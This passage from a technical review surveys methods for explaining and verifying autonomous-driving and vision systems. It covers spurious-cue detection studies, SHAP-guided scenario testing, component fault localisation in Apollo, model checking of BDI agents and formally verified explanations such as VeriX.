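In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) examined what happens when the tester doesn't know which cue to look for. They trained networks to estimate a child's age group from a hand X-ray, grade knee arthritis and recognise dog breeds. For the faulty models, they added a false cue (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) to the training images of one class.

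To confirm the fault, they added the cue to images that lacked it and that the model had placed in other classes. They then measured what share of these images moved to the class associated with the cue. They classed a model as faulty if this share exceeded 0.85, and as sound if it was below 0.1 for every cue and class.

They then compared heat maps from four attribution methods, using a visual similarity score on which 0.2 to 0.4 is weak, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and above 0.75 is high. The ranges below cover all four methods on the hand X-rays.

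| What the researchers compared | Hospital tag | Background blur |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty model's map of an image with the cue, against an ideal map that highlights only the cue | 0.65–0.81 | 0.13–0.21 |
| Faulty and sound models' maps of images without the cue | 0.35–0.75 | 0.24–0.64 |
| Faulty and sound models' maps of images with the cue | 0.51–0.68 | 0.47–0.51 |

In the first row, the tester already suspects the cue and computes a map for an image that contains it. The maps found the tag fairly well but almost entirely missed the blur. In the second row, the tester doesn't know about the cue and sees only images without it, so a high value means the faulty model looks normal. The third row measures false alarms. The methods gave moderately similar maps for both models, and they highlighted the tag even for models that did not rely on it. Guided backpropagation was the best at finding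 a known tag and the most prone to false alarms.

The second row is weaker evidence than the researchers suggest. For three of the four methods the similarity was below 0.4, so the maps from faulty and sound models did differ. To interpret that difference, a tester would need to know how much the maps of two sound models differ.

TCAV detected reliance on the tag and the stripes, but not the blur, when the researchers tested those concepts directly. When they tested only medically relevant concepts, such as the wrist and finger joints, TCAV's results did not differ significantly between the faulty and sound models. TCAV raised fewer false alarms than the heat maps.

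The third type of explanation ranks the training images by their influence on a decision. For a tagged image, the faulty model's most influential training images were more often from the same class. Testers usually take such a match as a good sign, so the researchers warn that it could create "illusory confidence" in a faulty model.

### Would people have released the faulty model?

The same study asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed model for deployment, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Thirty were machine-learning researchers, 21 were practitioners, and about half of all participants had trained a model before. One group received a warning about possible false cues, and the other did not. The table gives the median ratings.

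| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heat map (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concepts (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

People rejected the faulty model only when they had both a warning and the concept scores. Without a warning, heat maps and concept scores lowered its median rating from 4 to 3, the middle of the scale, so they may have raised some doubt. Influential training images produced the same lukewarm rating for every model.

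Adebayo and colleagues conclude that these methods can confirm that a model relies on a visible false cue when the tester already suspects it. With a heat map, the tester must use images that contain the cue and compute the map for the class associated with it. At the crosswalk, the tester would need a scene with brake lights and a heat map for "stop". For a tester who already suspects the brake lights, erasing the lead car is a more direct test.

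### A trained classifier in place of the tester

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues replied the same year in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022). They argued that the earlier measures were hard to interpret and that testers could not use them to compare types of explanation. In a toy example, heat maps of pure noise scored 0.965 on the known-cue measure, close to the 1.000 for perfect ones. The example's simple images may partly explain the high score for noise, since Adebayo and colleagues report that two images of random noise score almost zero on the same similarity measure.

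Cardozo and colleagues replaced the human tester with a classifier. They trained 100 faulty and 100 sound models for each of three false cues: a small square, a stripe and random noise. The models' task was to identify simple computer-generated shapes from two datasets, dSprites and 3dshapes. The classifier learned from the explanations of 70 models of each kind, then judged from one explanation whether an unfamiliar model was faulty. Its accuracy is the explainer divergence score, and guessing gives 0.5. Each range below covers all three cues.

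| Explanation | dSprites | 3dshapes |
|---|---|---|
| Heat maps (integrated gradients) | 0.72–0.83 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Influential training images | 0.80–0.89 | 0.68–0.87 |
| Concepts | 0.71–0.74 | 0.57–0.72 |

On 3dshapes, the classifier identified faulty models almost perfectly from heat maps of images that neither contained the cue nor belonged to the affected class. Cardozo and colleagues report that these maps contained no obvious signal a person could use.

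The two studies are compatible because the heat maps contained information about the fault that people could not see. The classifier had a large advantage over a tester who doesn't know the cue, because it learned from 70 models with the same fault. To train a classifier in this way to detect driving networks that ignore pedestrians, a developer would have to build networks with that fault, and would therefore already know to test for it. The method would be more useful if a classifier trained on some faults could recognise different ones, and if it worked on real road images rather than simple shapes.

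### Finding the flawed player

Olson and colleagues had more success with human testers. They trained two agents to play Space Invaders, an arcade game in which a ship shoots at descending aliens, and hid the ship from one of them. The flawed agent needed more training but reached nearly the same average score, and people could not reliably identify it by watching the two play.

The explanation software generated counterfactual images in three steps. An encoder compressed the game screen into a short code that left out the information relevant to the choice of action. The software then searched for a small change to the agent's internal values that would make a different action more likely. Finally, a generator combined the code with the new action probabilities to draw a complete screen. In a separate study, 30 people rated these screens 4.00 out of 6 for realism, compared with 4.97 for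 real ones.

Sixty people without machine-learning expertise took part in the main study. They played the game for five minutes, watched a video of each agent, and said which one they thought was faulty. They then examined 20 explanations, ten for each agent, and answered again. Half of them saw the generated counterfactuals. The other half saw the most similar real screen, out of 25 million, on which the agent had acted differently.

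| Group of 30 | Correct from video | Correct after explanations | Named the exact flaw afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated counterfactuals | 17 (57%) | 27 (90%) | 60% |
| Most similar real screens | 19 (63%) | 14 (47%) | 17% |

Nobody in either group had named the exact flaw from the video. The generated images revealed it because the ship never moved in any counterfactual for the flawed agent. The real screens often differed from the original in many other ways, such as extra aliens or a restarted game, which made the relevant difference hard to find. The real screens clearly didn't help, although the fall from 19 to 14 correct answers was not statistically significant.

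This task was easier than a release test. Participants knew that one of the two agents was faulty and chose the flaw from four options. A tester with a single car has no fault-free copy to compare it with and no list of possible flaws. The generator also sometimes deleted small objects such as the ship's shots. A distant pedestrian also occupies few pixels, so this weakness could matter on a road. Olson and colleagues leave open whether the method would work on other kinds of images.

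### Confidence without accuracy

Every participant in both groups said the explanations were useful, including those whose group did worse afterwards. But among those who saw real screens, the number who answered "can't tell" rose from two to seven, so at least some of them became less sure. The study is evidence that people can value an explanation that does not help them, but not direct evidence that it makes them more confident.

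A poor explanation can also be worse than none. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports experiments in which people learned to predict an image classifier's decisions. Those given a control map, which highlighted whatever stood out in the image regardless of the classifier, predicted less well than those given no map. If Clark and colleagues are right that common attribution methods mostly highlight what stands out, some ordinary heat maps could have a similar effect.

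*Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (2022) used artificial images in which an animal's colour was a planted bias. Two leading explanation methods did not help people significantly more than a simple baseline that used only the model's outputs, although counterfactual images helped them find the strongest bias.

Even a complete and correct explanation may not be enough for people to find a model's faults. Adebayo and colleagues cite an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which participants struggled to find mistakes in simple models of house prices, although they could see every coefficient.

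Recent research still measures trust separately from fault-finding. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students with at least a year's experience in computer vision each rated 60 heat maps. They rated how strongly they agreed that each map gave enough information to understand the decision and that it made them trust the classification. Neither rating measures whether a student could spot a faulty model.

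A brief literature search found no study from 2025 or 2026 in which engineers or safety assessors used computed explanations to look for faults. The closest evidence on professionals comes from the 2022 study, in which 51 machine-learning researchers and practitioners judged a dog-breed classifier.

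## Can explanations guide the search for failures and their causes?

An explanation that would be poor evidence for approving a car can still tell a tester where to look next. The next test shows whether the explanation was right, so a wrong one costs time but doesn't clear a faulty car. Testers can use explanations this way in a loop:

1. Run scenarios until the car fails one.
2. Explain the failure. If the car hit a pedestrian at a crosswalk, the explanation might be that no car ahead was braking.
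3. Turn the explanation into a hypothesis that predicts other results, such as "the car yields only when the car ahead brakes".
4. Generate scenarios that could refute the hypothesis, some with a braking car ahead and some without, but otherwise the same.
5. Repair the car and run all the scenarios again, including those it passed before, because a repair can cause new failures.

Step 4 requires care. Shaw, Pennada and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems* that deleting a vehicle can change the result even if it never interacts with the car under test, because it may have been delaying another vehicle that does.

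### Choosing where to test

A simulated scenario has many settings, such as the speed of the car ahead and the density of the fog, and a tester can't try every combination. Li, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *QUANTIVA*, use explanations to decide how to divide up the combinations. Their method, QuantiVA, works as follows:

1. Run at least 1,000 simulations with different settings θ. For each, record ρ(θ), the smallest distance between the car and any other road user. A run fails if this distance is below 0.2 metres.
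2. Train a small neural network f, called the surrogate, to predict the distance from the settings.
3. Run new simulations with random settings and find λ, the surrogate's largest error on them.
4. Use verification software to check that f(θ) − λ ≥ 0.2 for every θ in the range. If so, certify the range as safe.
5. If the check fails, add more simulations, retrain the surrogate and try again, for up to six rounds.
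6. If it still fails, compute SHAP values, which measure how much each setting contributes to the surrogate's predictions. Take the setting with the largest average contribution, cut its range in half, and repeat the procedure on each half.

The guarantee depends on K, the number of new simulations in step 3:

K ≥ (2/ε) × (ln(1/η) + 1)

The researchers chose ε = 0.01 and η = 0.001, which requires 1,582 simulations. The tester can then say with 99.9 per cent confidence that the surrogate's error exceeds λ for at most 1 per cent of settings. If the check in step 4 also succeeds, the car keeps its distance in at least 99 per cent of settings. Running 1,582 simulations without a failure would alone support a slightly stronger claim, a failure rate of at most 0.44 per cent at the same confidence. But the surrogate also predicts the safety margin at every setting and shows which settings reduce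 it. Both figures assume that all settings are equally likely, which is not true on real roads.

Li and colleagues tested Interfuser, which ranked first on the public leaderboard of the CARLA simulator, in nine versions of five scenarios and found failures in four of the versions. In one emergency-braking version, the sun's height stood out in the SHAP values. Splitting the range of sun heights cut λ from 8.21 to 1.32 metres, and the researchers could then certify one of the halves. In a pedestrian-crossing version, the car came too close more often in clear air and under a high sun. The researchers suggest that Interfuser drives more cautiously in fog and darkness.

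These SHAP values explain the surrogate, and the method often uses them when the surrogate is inaccurate. Because the surrogate can be wrong by 8 metres, they may not accurately explain the car's behaviour. A badly chosen split wastes simulations, but the guarantee for each half doesn't depend on the explanation, because each half goes through the full check again.

A large λ also helped reveal defects. Similar scenes should produce similar driving, which a surrogate can learn easily, so the researchers inspected the cases where the surrogate couldn't learn the driving. They found that Interfuser stopped in the middle of the road for red lights that were still far away, detected a red light that didn't exist, and braked repeatedly for the same stop line. A collision test could miss all three defects because they make the car more cautious.

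For comparison, the researchers used a genetic algorithm, which creates new test settings by recombining and altering the most dangerous ones found so far. With a 14-day limit, it searched four of the versions in which QuantiVA had found no failures. It found failures in only one of them (6 in 3,150 runs), all outside the part that QuantiVA had certified.

This result supports the certificates but doesn't show that the explanations helped. Testing that would have required comparing SHAP-guided splits with splits chosen at random or in a fixed order. But the explanations took only about two minutes per version, while the simulations took an average of 390 hours.

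### Grouping errors

A perception network may misread thousands of images, and an engineer can't study an explanation of each one. HUDD and its successors compute a heat map for every misread image and group images with similar maps. An engineer then looks at a few images from each group and tries to name what they share, such as pedestrians partly hidden by parked cars. To test this, the engineer can collect new images with the same feature and see whether the network misreads them too. If it does, the engineer can use the new images to retrain it.

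The quality of the groups depends on the quality of the heat maps. If the maps mostly highlight whatever stands out in an image, as Clark and colleagues found for networks that distinguish cats from dogs, a group may contain images that look alike but that the network misread for different reasons. The engineer can guard against this by also testing similar images without the suspected feature.

### Finding the faulty component

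In modular driving software, localisation tracks the car's position, perception detects objects, prediction estimates where they will go, planning chooses a path and control carries it out. The components pass their results to one another as messages, and a collision can start with an error in any component.

Wan, Huai and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, give the example of an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian pushing a bicycle. According to the accident investigators, the software predicted her path wrongly because its perception component kept changing its classification of her, and each change cleared the record of her movement.

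Their tool finds the cause by asking what would have happened if a component had worked perfectly. A simulator holds the true position and future path of every object, so it can supply ideal output for perception, prediction and localisation. It can also move the car exactly along its planned path, which amounts to ideal control. No ideal planner exists, so the tool deals with planning by elimination:

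1. Replace the output of every other component with ideal output and run the scenario again. If the violation still occurs, blame planning and report the first plan that breaks a rule.
2. If the violation disappears, replace the other components one at a time. Blame the one whose replacement prevents the violation.
3. Find the last message from that component that would have prevented the violation if it had been correct. Each new run halves the number of candidates.

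A component that runs ten times a second produces 1,200 messages in a two-minute test. Because 2¹¹ = 2,048, which is more than 1,200, the third step needs at most 11 runs.

Wan and colleagues tested the tool on Baidu's open-source driving software, Apollo 7.0, with eight real bugs and a set of injected faults. It identified the right component every time and the right message in all but one case, an injected control fault. It took at most 21 minutes, whereas an experienced researcher on the team often needed half a day or a day to understand one run. The researchers did not compare it with another tool.

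These near-perfect scores are weak evidence of how well the tool would handle unknown faults. Seven of the eight real bugs were in planning, so a tool that always named planning as the cause would have scored seven out of eight. The researchers injected faults by altering the components' output messages, and the tool works by replacing those same messages. An unknown fault may not fit this pattern as well. For example, if perception and control were both faulty and either fault was enough to cause a collision, replacing one component's messages would leave the other component to cause it, and the second step would find nothing.

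The tool assumes a single faulty component. Wan and colleagues argue that two independent faults are very unlikely to cause the same violation, but faults may not be independent. Heavy rain, for instance, could expose weaknesses in perception and control at the same time.

### From component to code

A developer who knows which component is at fault still has to find the fault within it. In one Apollo bug, the car failed to overtake a nearly stationary vehicle because of a single faulty condition in the prediction component, which has more than 29,000 lines of code. The condition discarded valid predicted paths for nearby vehicles, so the software chose a wrong path that appeared to block the overtaking.

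*Hierarchical Fault Localization for Autonomous Driving Systems with Hypothesis Validation and Intent Analysis* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes HINT, which uses language models to trace such failures to the code. Software reconstructs an overhead view of the scene from the recording of one failed run, and a language model describes what happened. The model then proposes which component is at fault, selects a check to run on the recording, and keeps, refines or rejects the proposal. HINT saves time by not running new simulations, but unlike Wan and colleagues' method, it can't show that correcting the component would have prevented the failure.

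HINT then lists the tasks that the component carried out and obtains two descriptions of each. One language-model agent describes what the task should do, using the design documents but not the code. Another describes what the code does without seeing the documents. HINT scores the mismatch V from 0 to 1 and reduces the score if the evidence is thin:

S = p₀ + (V − p₀) × R_d × R_c

Here R_d is how reliable the evidence from the documents is, R_c is how completely HINT could follow the code, and p₀ is 1 divided by the number of tasks. Suppose one of ten tasks has a mismatch of 0.9, with R_d = 0.5 and R_c = 0.8. Its suspicion score is 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.42. HINT drops tasks that score below 0.3 and ranks the functions in the remaining tasks.

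The researchers tested HINT on Apollo 9.0 with 63 injected faults and nine real bugs. They compared it with Claude Code, a general coding agent, which received the failure record, the design documents and the code. The table shows how often each method listed the faulty class (a unit of code that groups related functions) among its first five candidates, and the faulty function among its first ten.

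| Method | Class, injected faults | Function, injected faults | Class, real bugs | Function, real bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HINT | 67% | 81% | 7 of 9 | 7 of 9 |
| Claude Code with HINT's checking scripts | 56% | 64% | 4 of 9 | 5 of 9 |
| Claude Code | 29% | 25% | 5 of 9 | 5 of 9 |

HINT did best in every column, but on real bugs it beat the better baseline by only two. None of the injected faults were in perception, and every failure in the benchmark appeared within five seconds of the faulty behaviour. Like the tool of Wan and colleagues, HINT assumes that one component is mainly responsible for a failure.

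Zheng and colleagues also tested HINT with and without the written description of the scene, a comparison the QuantiVA study lacks. HINT named the right component for eight of the nine real bugs with the description, and for three without it. This is direct evidence that explaining a failure helps locate its cause, although nine bugs are a small sample.

Little other research exists on this problem. Shaw and colleagues searched the literature from 2015 to early 2025 and found only 15 papers on debugging driving systems, and no tool that could automatically identify the lines of code responsible for a failure. HINT came later and gets closer, but it ranks whole functions, and the average repair in one of the 15 papers changed 104 lines. Shaw and colleagues call for research on failures with several causes and on systems already in use, and for shared terms that would make studies easier to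 compare.

Zheng and colleagues cite earlier research in which tools that ranked suspicious code did not always shorten repair time. Their own evaluation measured how high the faulty code ranked, so it doesn't show whether developers would fix bugs sooner.

### Components that justify their outputs

If each component's output comes with reasons, a tester can look for the component whose reasons are faulty. Gilpin's *How We Test Self-Driving Cars And How We Explain Their Failures* presents a design in which every subsystem has a "reasonableness monitor". The monitor converts the subsystem's output into simple statements and compares them with rules and a database of commonsense facts. It then labels the output reasonable or unreasonable and gives a justification. For instance, it accepts the label "adult pedestrian" for an object on a street because the object is about the right size.

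When the subsystems disagree, a program called the synthesizer evaluates their justifications against a ranked list of goals, with passenger safety first and efficiency last. Gilpin illustrates this with a simulation of the Uber crash. The vision monitor detects that the vision system's labels are inconsistent and recommends discounting them. The monitor for the lidar, a laser sensor, reports a large moving object to avoid. A third monitor, which has data only on the car's steady forward motion, recommends proceeding. The synthesizer's output is to veer and slow down, with an explanation of which subsystem it discounted and why.

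A tester could use that record to find the suspect subsystem without running the scenario again. Gilpin gives examples but no measured results, so it is unclear how often the monitors would miss a fault or raise a false alarm. If a subsystem misses a pedestrian entirely, its monitor has no detection to check, and the synthesizer depends on another sensor to pick up the pedestrian.

Eris and Wagner (2025), in *Revolutionizing Validation and Verification*, propose a tool that would explain failed tests to engineers. The paper is a research plan and reports no results. A language model would write test scenarios from the safety requirements, a simulator would run them, and a chatbot would answer questions about the outcome. In their invented example, an emergency brake engages late because the software gave a wrong lidar reading priority over a correct camera reading.

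An engineer who received that explanation would know where to start. But the planned evaluation relies on expert feedback and field studies, and the proposal does not describe a way to check that an explanation identifies the true cause. One could do this by correcting the lidar reading and running the scenario again, as Wan and colleagues do with their components.

### When there are no components to blame

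None of these component-based methods transfers easily to an end-to-end model. Shaw and colleagues left such models out of their review because debugging them is largely general neural-network analysis. Zheng and colleagues also call end-to-end models a different setting.

The main obstacle is that a tester has no correct values to insert into a network's middle layers. A simulator can supply a pedestrian's true position, but nobody knows what those thousands of internal values should be. The network may also use the same values to detect the pedestrian and to plan the path, so changing them can affect both. Repair is harder too, because retraining adjusts weights that the network uses in many situations. Shaw and colleagues warn that even in a single image classifier, correcting one error can shift the failure to another scenario.

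Cercola and colleagues found out why Alpamayo-1.5 hit stationary obstacles, but they had to design experiments specifically for that failure. It occurred because one part of the model only weakly influenced another, so a developer has no faulty line of code to correct.

Driving VLAs have one intermediate output that a person can read and replace, the reasoning trace. Nguyen and colleagues got a stuck Alpamayo 1.5 moving again by replacing its false traces, and so located the fault in the text, much as Wan and colleagues locate a fault in a message. If a correct trace doesn't fix the driving, the tester learns less, because the planner may make little use of the text.

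## Can a system's reasons be proved?

The tests described so far try a limited number of cases. A tester who erases the lead car from ten scenes learns how the system behaves in those ten. A proof can cover every case in a stated range without exception, whereas QuantiVA's guarantee allows exceptions in up to 1 per cent of settings. Researchers have proved claims about a system's reasons in two ways. Some write the decision-making part of the system as a program with explicit reasons and check every way it can run. Others take a trained neural network and prove that certain parts of its input were enough to determine its decision.

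### Programs that store their reasons

A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent is a program that stores its reasons as data. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025) defines beliefs as what the agent knows about the world, desires as what it wants, and intentions as what it pursues. The terms come from a philosophical account of human planning. In the program, a belief is a statement stored as true, such as "pedestrian waiting", though it may be false.

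Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, place a BDI agent above ordinary controllers, which handle continuous quantities such as speed and thrust. An abstraction engine between the agent and the controllers turns measurements into beliefs. On a satellite, for example, it can turn a drop in fuel pressure into the belief that a thruster is broken. The agent selects a plan and sends instructions back down to the controllers.

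Each plan has a trigger, a guard and a body. In the researchers' cruise-control program, one plan's trigger is the goal of driving at the speed limit. Its guard requires a belief that the car is a safe distance from the one ahead, and no belief that the driver is accelerating or braking. Its body tells the car to accelerate. When this plan runs, the conditions in its guard are a faithful explanation of the acceleration, because the program can't run the plan unless they hold.

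### Checking every run

A model checker is software that explores every state a program can reach and tests whether a stated property always holds. Dennis and colleagues use one called Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF), which runs the agent's actual code and not a simplified model of it. In outline, it works as follows:

1. Start the program with one combination of the beliefs that could arrive from outside.
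2. When the program takes an action, branch, with one branch for each combination that could arrive next.
3. When a branch ends or reaches a state already explored, return to an earlier branching point and take another branch.
4. If a branch violates the property, report the run that led there. If no branches remain, the property holds.

Suppose that the agent at the crosswalk can receive two beliefs, "pedestrian waiting" and "car ahead braking". The tester requires that it never drives on while it believes that a pedestrian is waiting:

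□(A drive_on → ¬B pedestrian_waiting)

Here □ means "at every moment", A marks an action, B marks a belief, → means "implies" and ¬ means "not". There are four combinations of beliefs. If "car ahead braking" is the only guard for braking, the checker will reach the combination with a pedestrian and no braking car, and report that the agent drove on. The tester only has to state what the car must do for pedestrians, and can find this fault without suspecting the brake lights.

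Dennis and colleagues proved a similar property of their cruise-control agent:

□(A accelerate → B safe)

Whenever the agent accelerates, it believes the car is a safe distance from the one ahead. The agent can receive four beliefs from outside, which gives 16 combinations, including one in which the driver is both accelerating and braking. For a version with several lanes, the researchers proved that the agent changes lane only when it believes the change is safe. Both properties are cases of a general requirement that an agent never chooses an action it believes to be unsafe.

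The cruise-control property doesn't require braking, so an agent could satisfy it by holding a steady speed until it hit the car in front. The real program has a plan to brake when the belief "safe" disappears, but this property doesn't test that plan. A tester would have to state and prove a second property about braking.

The paper gives state counts for a satellite agent that has to reach its place in a formation, but not for the cruise control. The checker explored 33 states in 10 seconds when the thrusters never failed. When any of three thrusters could break, a check covered 16,609 states and took an hour and 19 minutes. The researchers had already tested this program in simulation and on a physical test rig, but model checking still exposed situations the program didn't handle, such as a repaired thruster that is reported broken again. The researchers added plans for these situations.

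Verification can involve many states even in a small driving example. *A Rational Agent Controlling an Autonomous Vehicle* (Fernandes, Custodio and colleagues, 2017) describes a taxi that moves on a grid. When a collision is unavoidable, the taxi must choose the obstacle that will do the least damage to it. The researchers verified this behavior for one arrangement of three obstacles, each with a low, moderate or high damage rating. That arrangement alone produced 25,465 states, with runs of up to 444 steps.

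### Correct choices from false beliefs

An ordinary safety requirement is that nothing bad ever happens, written □¬bad. Dennis and colleagues replace it with □B¬bad, which requires only that the agent always believes nothing bad is happening. This lets them verify the agent without modelling the world around it, but the proof covers only the agent's choices, not their results.

Suppose the camera software misses the pedestrian at the crosswalk. The agent has no belief that anyone is waiting, so it follows its plans and drives on. The car hits the pedestrian even though the proof still holds.

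The researchers add assumptions to reach conclusions about the world. Their cruise control builds on a separate proof, by Loos and colleagues, that cars don't collide if they keep a distance calculated from their speeds, braking power and reaction time. The agent's proof can be combined with that one only if the software calculates "safe" correctly. In another example, a robot searches a grid of nine squares for a trapped person. The checker proved that if the robot never believes it sees anyone, it will eventually believe it has visited every square. To conclude that the robot will find the person, the researchers also had to assume that its sensors and motors work and that the person stays still.

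Writing out the assumptions lets a tester check each one by other means. A simulation also depends on assumptions about the world, though they may be hidden in its code. But on a city street, assuming "the sensors work" means assuming that most of what makes driving hard to automate has been solved.

### How large a program can be

Each additional yes-or-no belief doubles the number of combinations, so ten beliefs give 1,024 and twenty give more than a million. In *Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning* (2016), Kamali, Dennis and colleagues encountered this growth in a program for vehicle platoons, in which a person drives the lead vehicle and the others follow automatically. They proved, among other properties, that a vehicle never starts changing lane to join a platoon unless it believes that the leader has agreed.

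Verifying the program of a single vehicle took about 12 hours, and verifying a whole platoon this way was infeasible. The researchers instead built a simplified model of a leader and three vehicles by hand, leaving out the vehicles' internal reasoning. They checked the model's timing with a different tool in under 3 seconds. They showed, for instance, that joining the platoon always takes between 50 and 90 seconds if each manoeuvre takes its expected time.

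They also left two procedures out of the verified program, one for keeping the platoon safe during a recoverable communication delay and one for dissolving it when the delay is unrecoverable. When these were included, the checker could not verify any property. Procedures for lost communication are among those a safety assessor would most want proved.

Later work has kept the proofs separate. Kamali, Linker and Fisher (2018), in *Modular Verification of Vehicle Platooning with Respect to Decisions, Space and Time*, added reasoning about the road space each vehicle needs. *Real-Time Model Checking for Closed-Loop Robot Reactive Planning* (2025) uses model checking to plan a robot's movements as it drives, and notes that verifying discrete decisions together with continuous motion remains difficult in general.

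### Proving what fixed a network's decision

A neural network has no guards to read, but a tester can ask which parts of its input were enough to fix its output. Let x be the input and f(x) the output. Divide the input features, such as pixels, into a set A that stays fixed and a set B that may change. A is a robust explanation if

|f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ δ for every x′ that matches x on A and differs from it by at most ε on each feature in B

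For classification, δ is zero, so the label can't change. The explanation is optimal if the tester can't move any feature from A to B without losing the guarantee. An abductive explanation is the version in which the features in B can take any value.

Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022), in *VeriX*, find such explanations by dropping features one at a time:

1. Rank the features by how much changing each one alone affects the output, starting with the least influential.
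2. Let the next feature vary along with those already dropped, and hold the rest fixed.
3. Ask a verifier, a program that reasons mathematically about the network, whether the output could change.
4. If it can't, drop the feature. If it can, keep the feature and save the verifier's counterexample, which is a counterfactual input.
5. Repeat until every feature has had its turn.

A simple version of the crosswalk example has three inputs, each between 0 and 1: p for the pedestrian, b for the brake lights ahead and s for sunlight. The car stops if p + b is at least 0.5. In the scene, all three inputs are 1, and each may vary from 0 to 1.

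| Inputs free to vary | Inputs held at 1 | Could the car fail to stop? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| s | p, b | No | Drop s |
| s, b | p | No, because p + b is at least 1 | Drop b |
| s, b, p | None | Yes, if p = b = 0 | Keep p |

The explanation is {p}. With the pedestrian in view, the car will stop regardless of the brake lights and the sunlight. A car that responds only to brake lights could not produce this explanation, so the explanation rules out that shortcut for this scene.

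The result depends on the order, however. If the procedure tries p before b, it drops the pedestrian and returns {b}, which is also optimal. The copying car also gives {b}, so a tester who sees {b} can't tell the two cars apart. To distinguish them, the tester can use the verifier to check whether the car always stops with the pedestrian present and everything else free to vary.

The explanation also depends on how far the inputs can change. If each can change by only 0.2, then p + b never falls below 1.6. No change that small can alter the decision, so the procedure drops all three inputs and the explanation is empty.

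### Digits, road signs and taxiways

Wu and colleagues tested VeriX on handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels and road signs of 32 by 32. The average explanation for a digit contained 181 pixels and took about 3 minutes to compute, while the average for a sign contained 357 pixels and took about 14 minutes. Explanations for digits often included black background pixels. In their example, identifying a "2" depends partly on the absence of white strokes that would make it a "0" or a "3". A heat map of the visible strokes might not show this.

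An earlier method called Anchors was much faster, at 13 and 26 seconds, but its explanations were larger and came with no guarantee. When the researchers kept the pixels in an Anchors explanation fixed and overlaid the rest of the image with 1,000 other images in turn, the network's answer stayed the same every time for only 37 of 100 digits and 15 of 100 signs.

The paper lists VeriX as 100 per cent robust, but that figure refers to much smaller changes, of at most 5 per cent of the brightness range for digits (about 13 levels on the usual scale from 0 to 255) and 0.5 per cent for signs (about 1 level). Erasing a pedestrian changes pixels by far more, so a proof at these settings would not show what the car does when the pedestrian is gone.

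VeriX was also applied to a network that helps an aircraft taxi by camera. The network receives a greyscale image of 27 by 54 pixels from a camera on the right wing and estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line. A controller uses this estimate to correct the aircraft's position. The explanations mostly contained the painted lines. Some also contained an empty patch at the bottom of the image, probably because the network has to detect that no centre line is there.

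These explanations guarantee that the estimate is stable, but not that it is right. In one published example, the aircraft was 1.75 metres from the line and the network estimated 1.55 metres. Wu and colleagues suggest that modest changes in brightness, such as those caused by weather, would not compromise taxiing. But the guarantee holds only if the pixels in the explanation keep their exact values, and a change in the weather would alter pixels across the whole image, including those showing the painted lines.

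### Scale and cost

VeriX calls the verifier once per feature, and each call becomes harder as the network grows. For a simple taxiing network, with input changes of up to 3 per cent, one explanation took just under 2 minutes. For a convolutional network, the type more often used for images, one took almost two and a half hours. An explanation for one road sign took more than three and a half hours. If the verifier can't determine whether a feature is needed, VeriX keeps it, so the explanation remains valid but may be larger than necessary.

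Researchers have since improved these speeds. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) reports computing explanations up to ten times faster for small, fully connected networks. For larger convolutional networks, it uses a weaker definition that allows for questions the verifier can't answer in practice. *FAME* (2026) presents the first explanations of their kind for a ResNet, a deeper type of image network, on small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset. Exact methods are intractable at that scale, so FAME relies on approximations and estimates how far its explanations are from the smallest possible. Alpamayo 1.5, with around ten billion parameters and several cameras, is far beyond this scale.

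| | Model checking a BDI agent | Formal explanation of a network |
|---|---|---|
| Cases covered | Every run, for all the incoming beliefs that the tester includes | One input and those within ε of it |
| Guarantee | Actions always fit beliefs in the stated way | The named features are enough to fix the output |
| Left open | Whether the beliefs are true | Whether the output is right |
| Reported time | 10 seconds to 12 hours per check | 2 minutes to 3.6 hours per image |
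| Scale reached | The decision program of one platoon vehicle | A ResNet on small photographs, by approximation |

For approving a car, the most important difference between a proof about an agent and a formal explanation is how many cases each covers. One proof can establish that the agent yields to every pedestrian it detects. A formal explanation applies to a single image, so a tester with 3,000 test scenes would need at least 3,000 explanations, and these would guarantee nothing about the next scene.

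### Should decisions be readable by design?

These results support building systems with a decision layer that people can read. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) recommends a BDI agent for this layer. The checker examines the code that will run in operation, but it does this beforehand, so it doesn't slow the system down. Engineers could also translate the proved properties into ordinary language so that people without formal training could check them against the system's requirements. Dennis and colleagues add that explicit reasons help investigators learn, after an accident or a near miss, what information the system had and what it was trying to achieve.

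One objection is that a car that follows readable rules may drive less well than one that uses an end-to-end model. The rules also work only with the beliefs that their designers thought to include. To handle a pedestrian who waves the car through, the designers would have to add a belief about the wave and plans that use it. The platoon program shows how soon such additions can make a proof impossible. Even then, a tester could still read the rules and run ordinary tests on them.

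Another objection is that the hard part moves into perception, because the rules inherit the mistakes of whatever network supplies their beliefs.

The study of Alpamayo-1.5 by Cercola and colleagues supports both the case for readable rules and the objection about perception. The model registered obstacles but barely took them into account in its plans, and a verified rule that received "obstacle ahead" as a belief would have called for braking. But reading obstacles from the model's internal values worked poorly on reconstructed streets, so a rule that relied on those readings could have made the vehicle brake for the wrong cars or miss ones it should have braked for.

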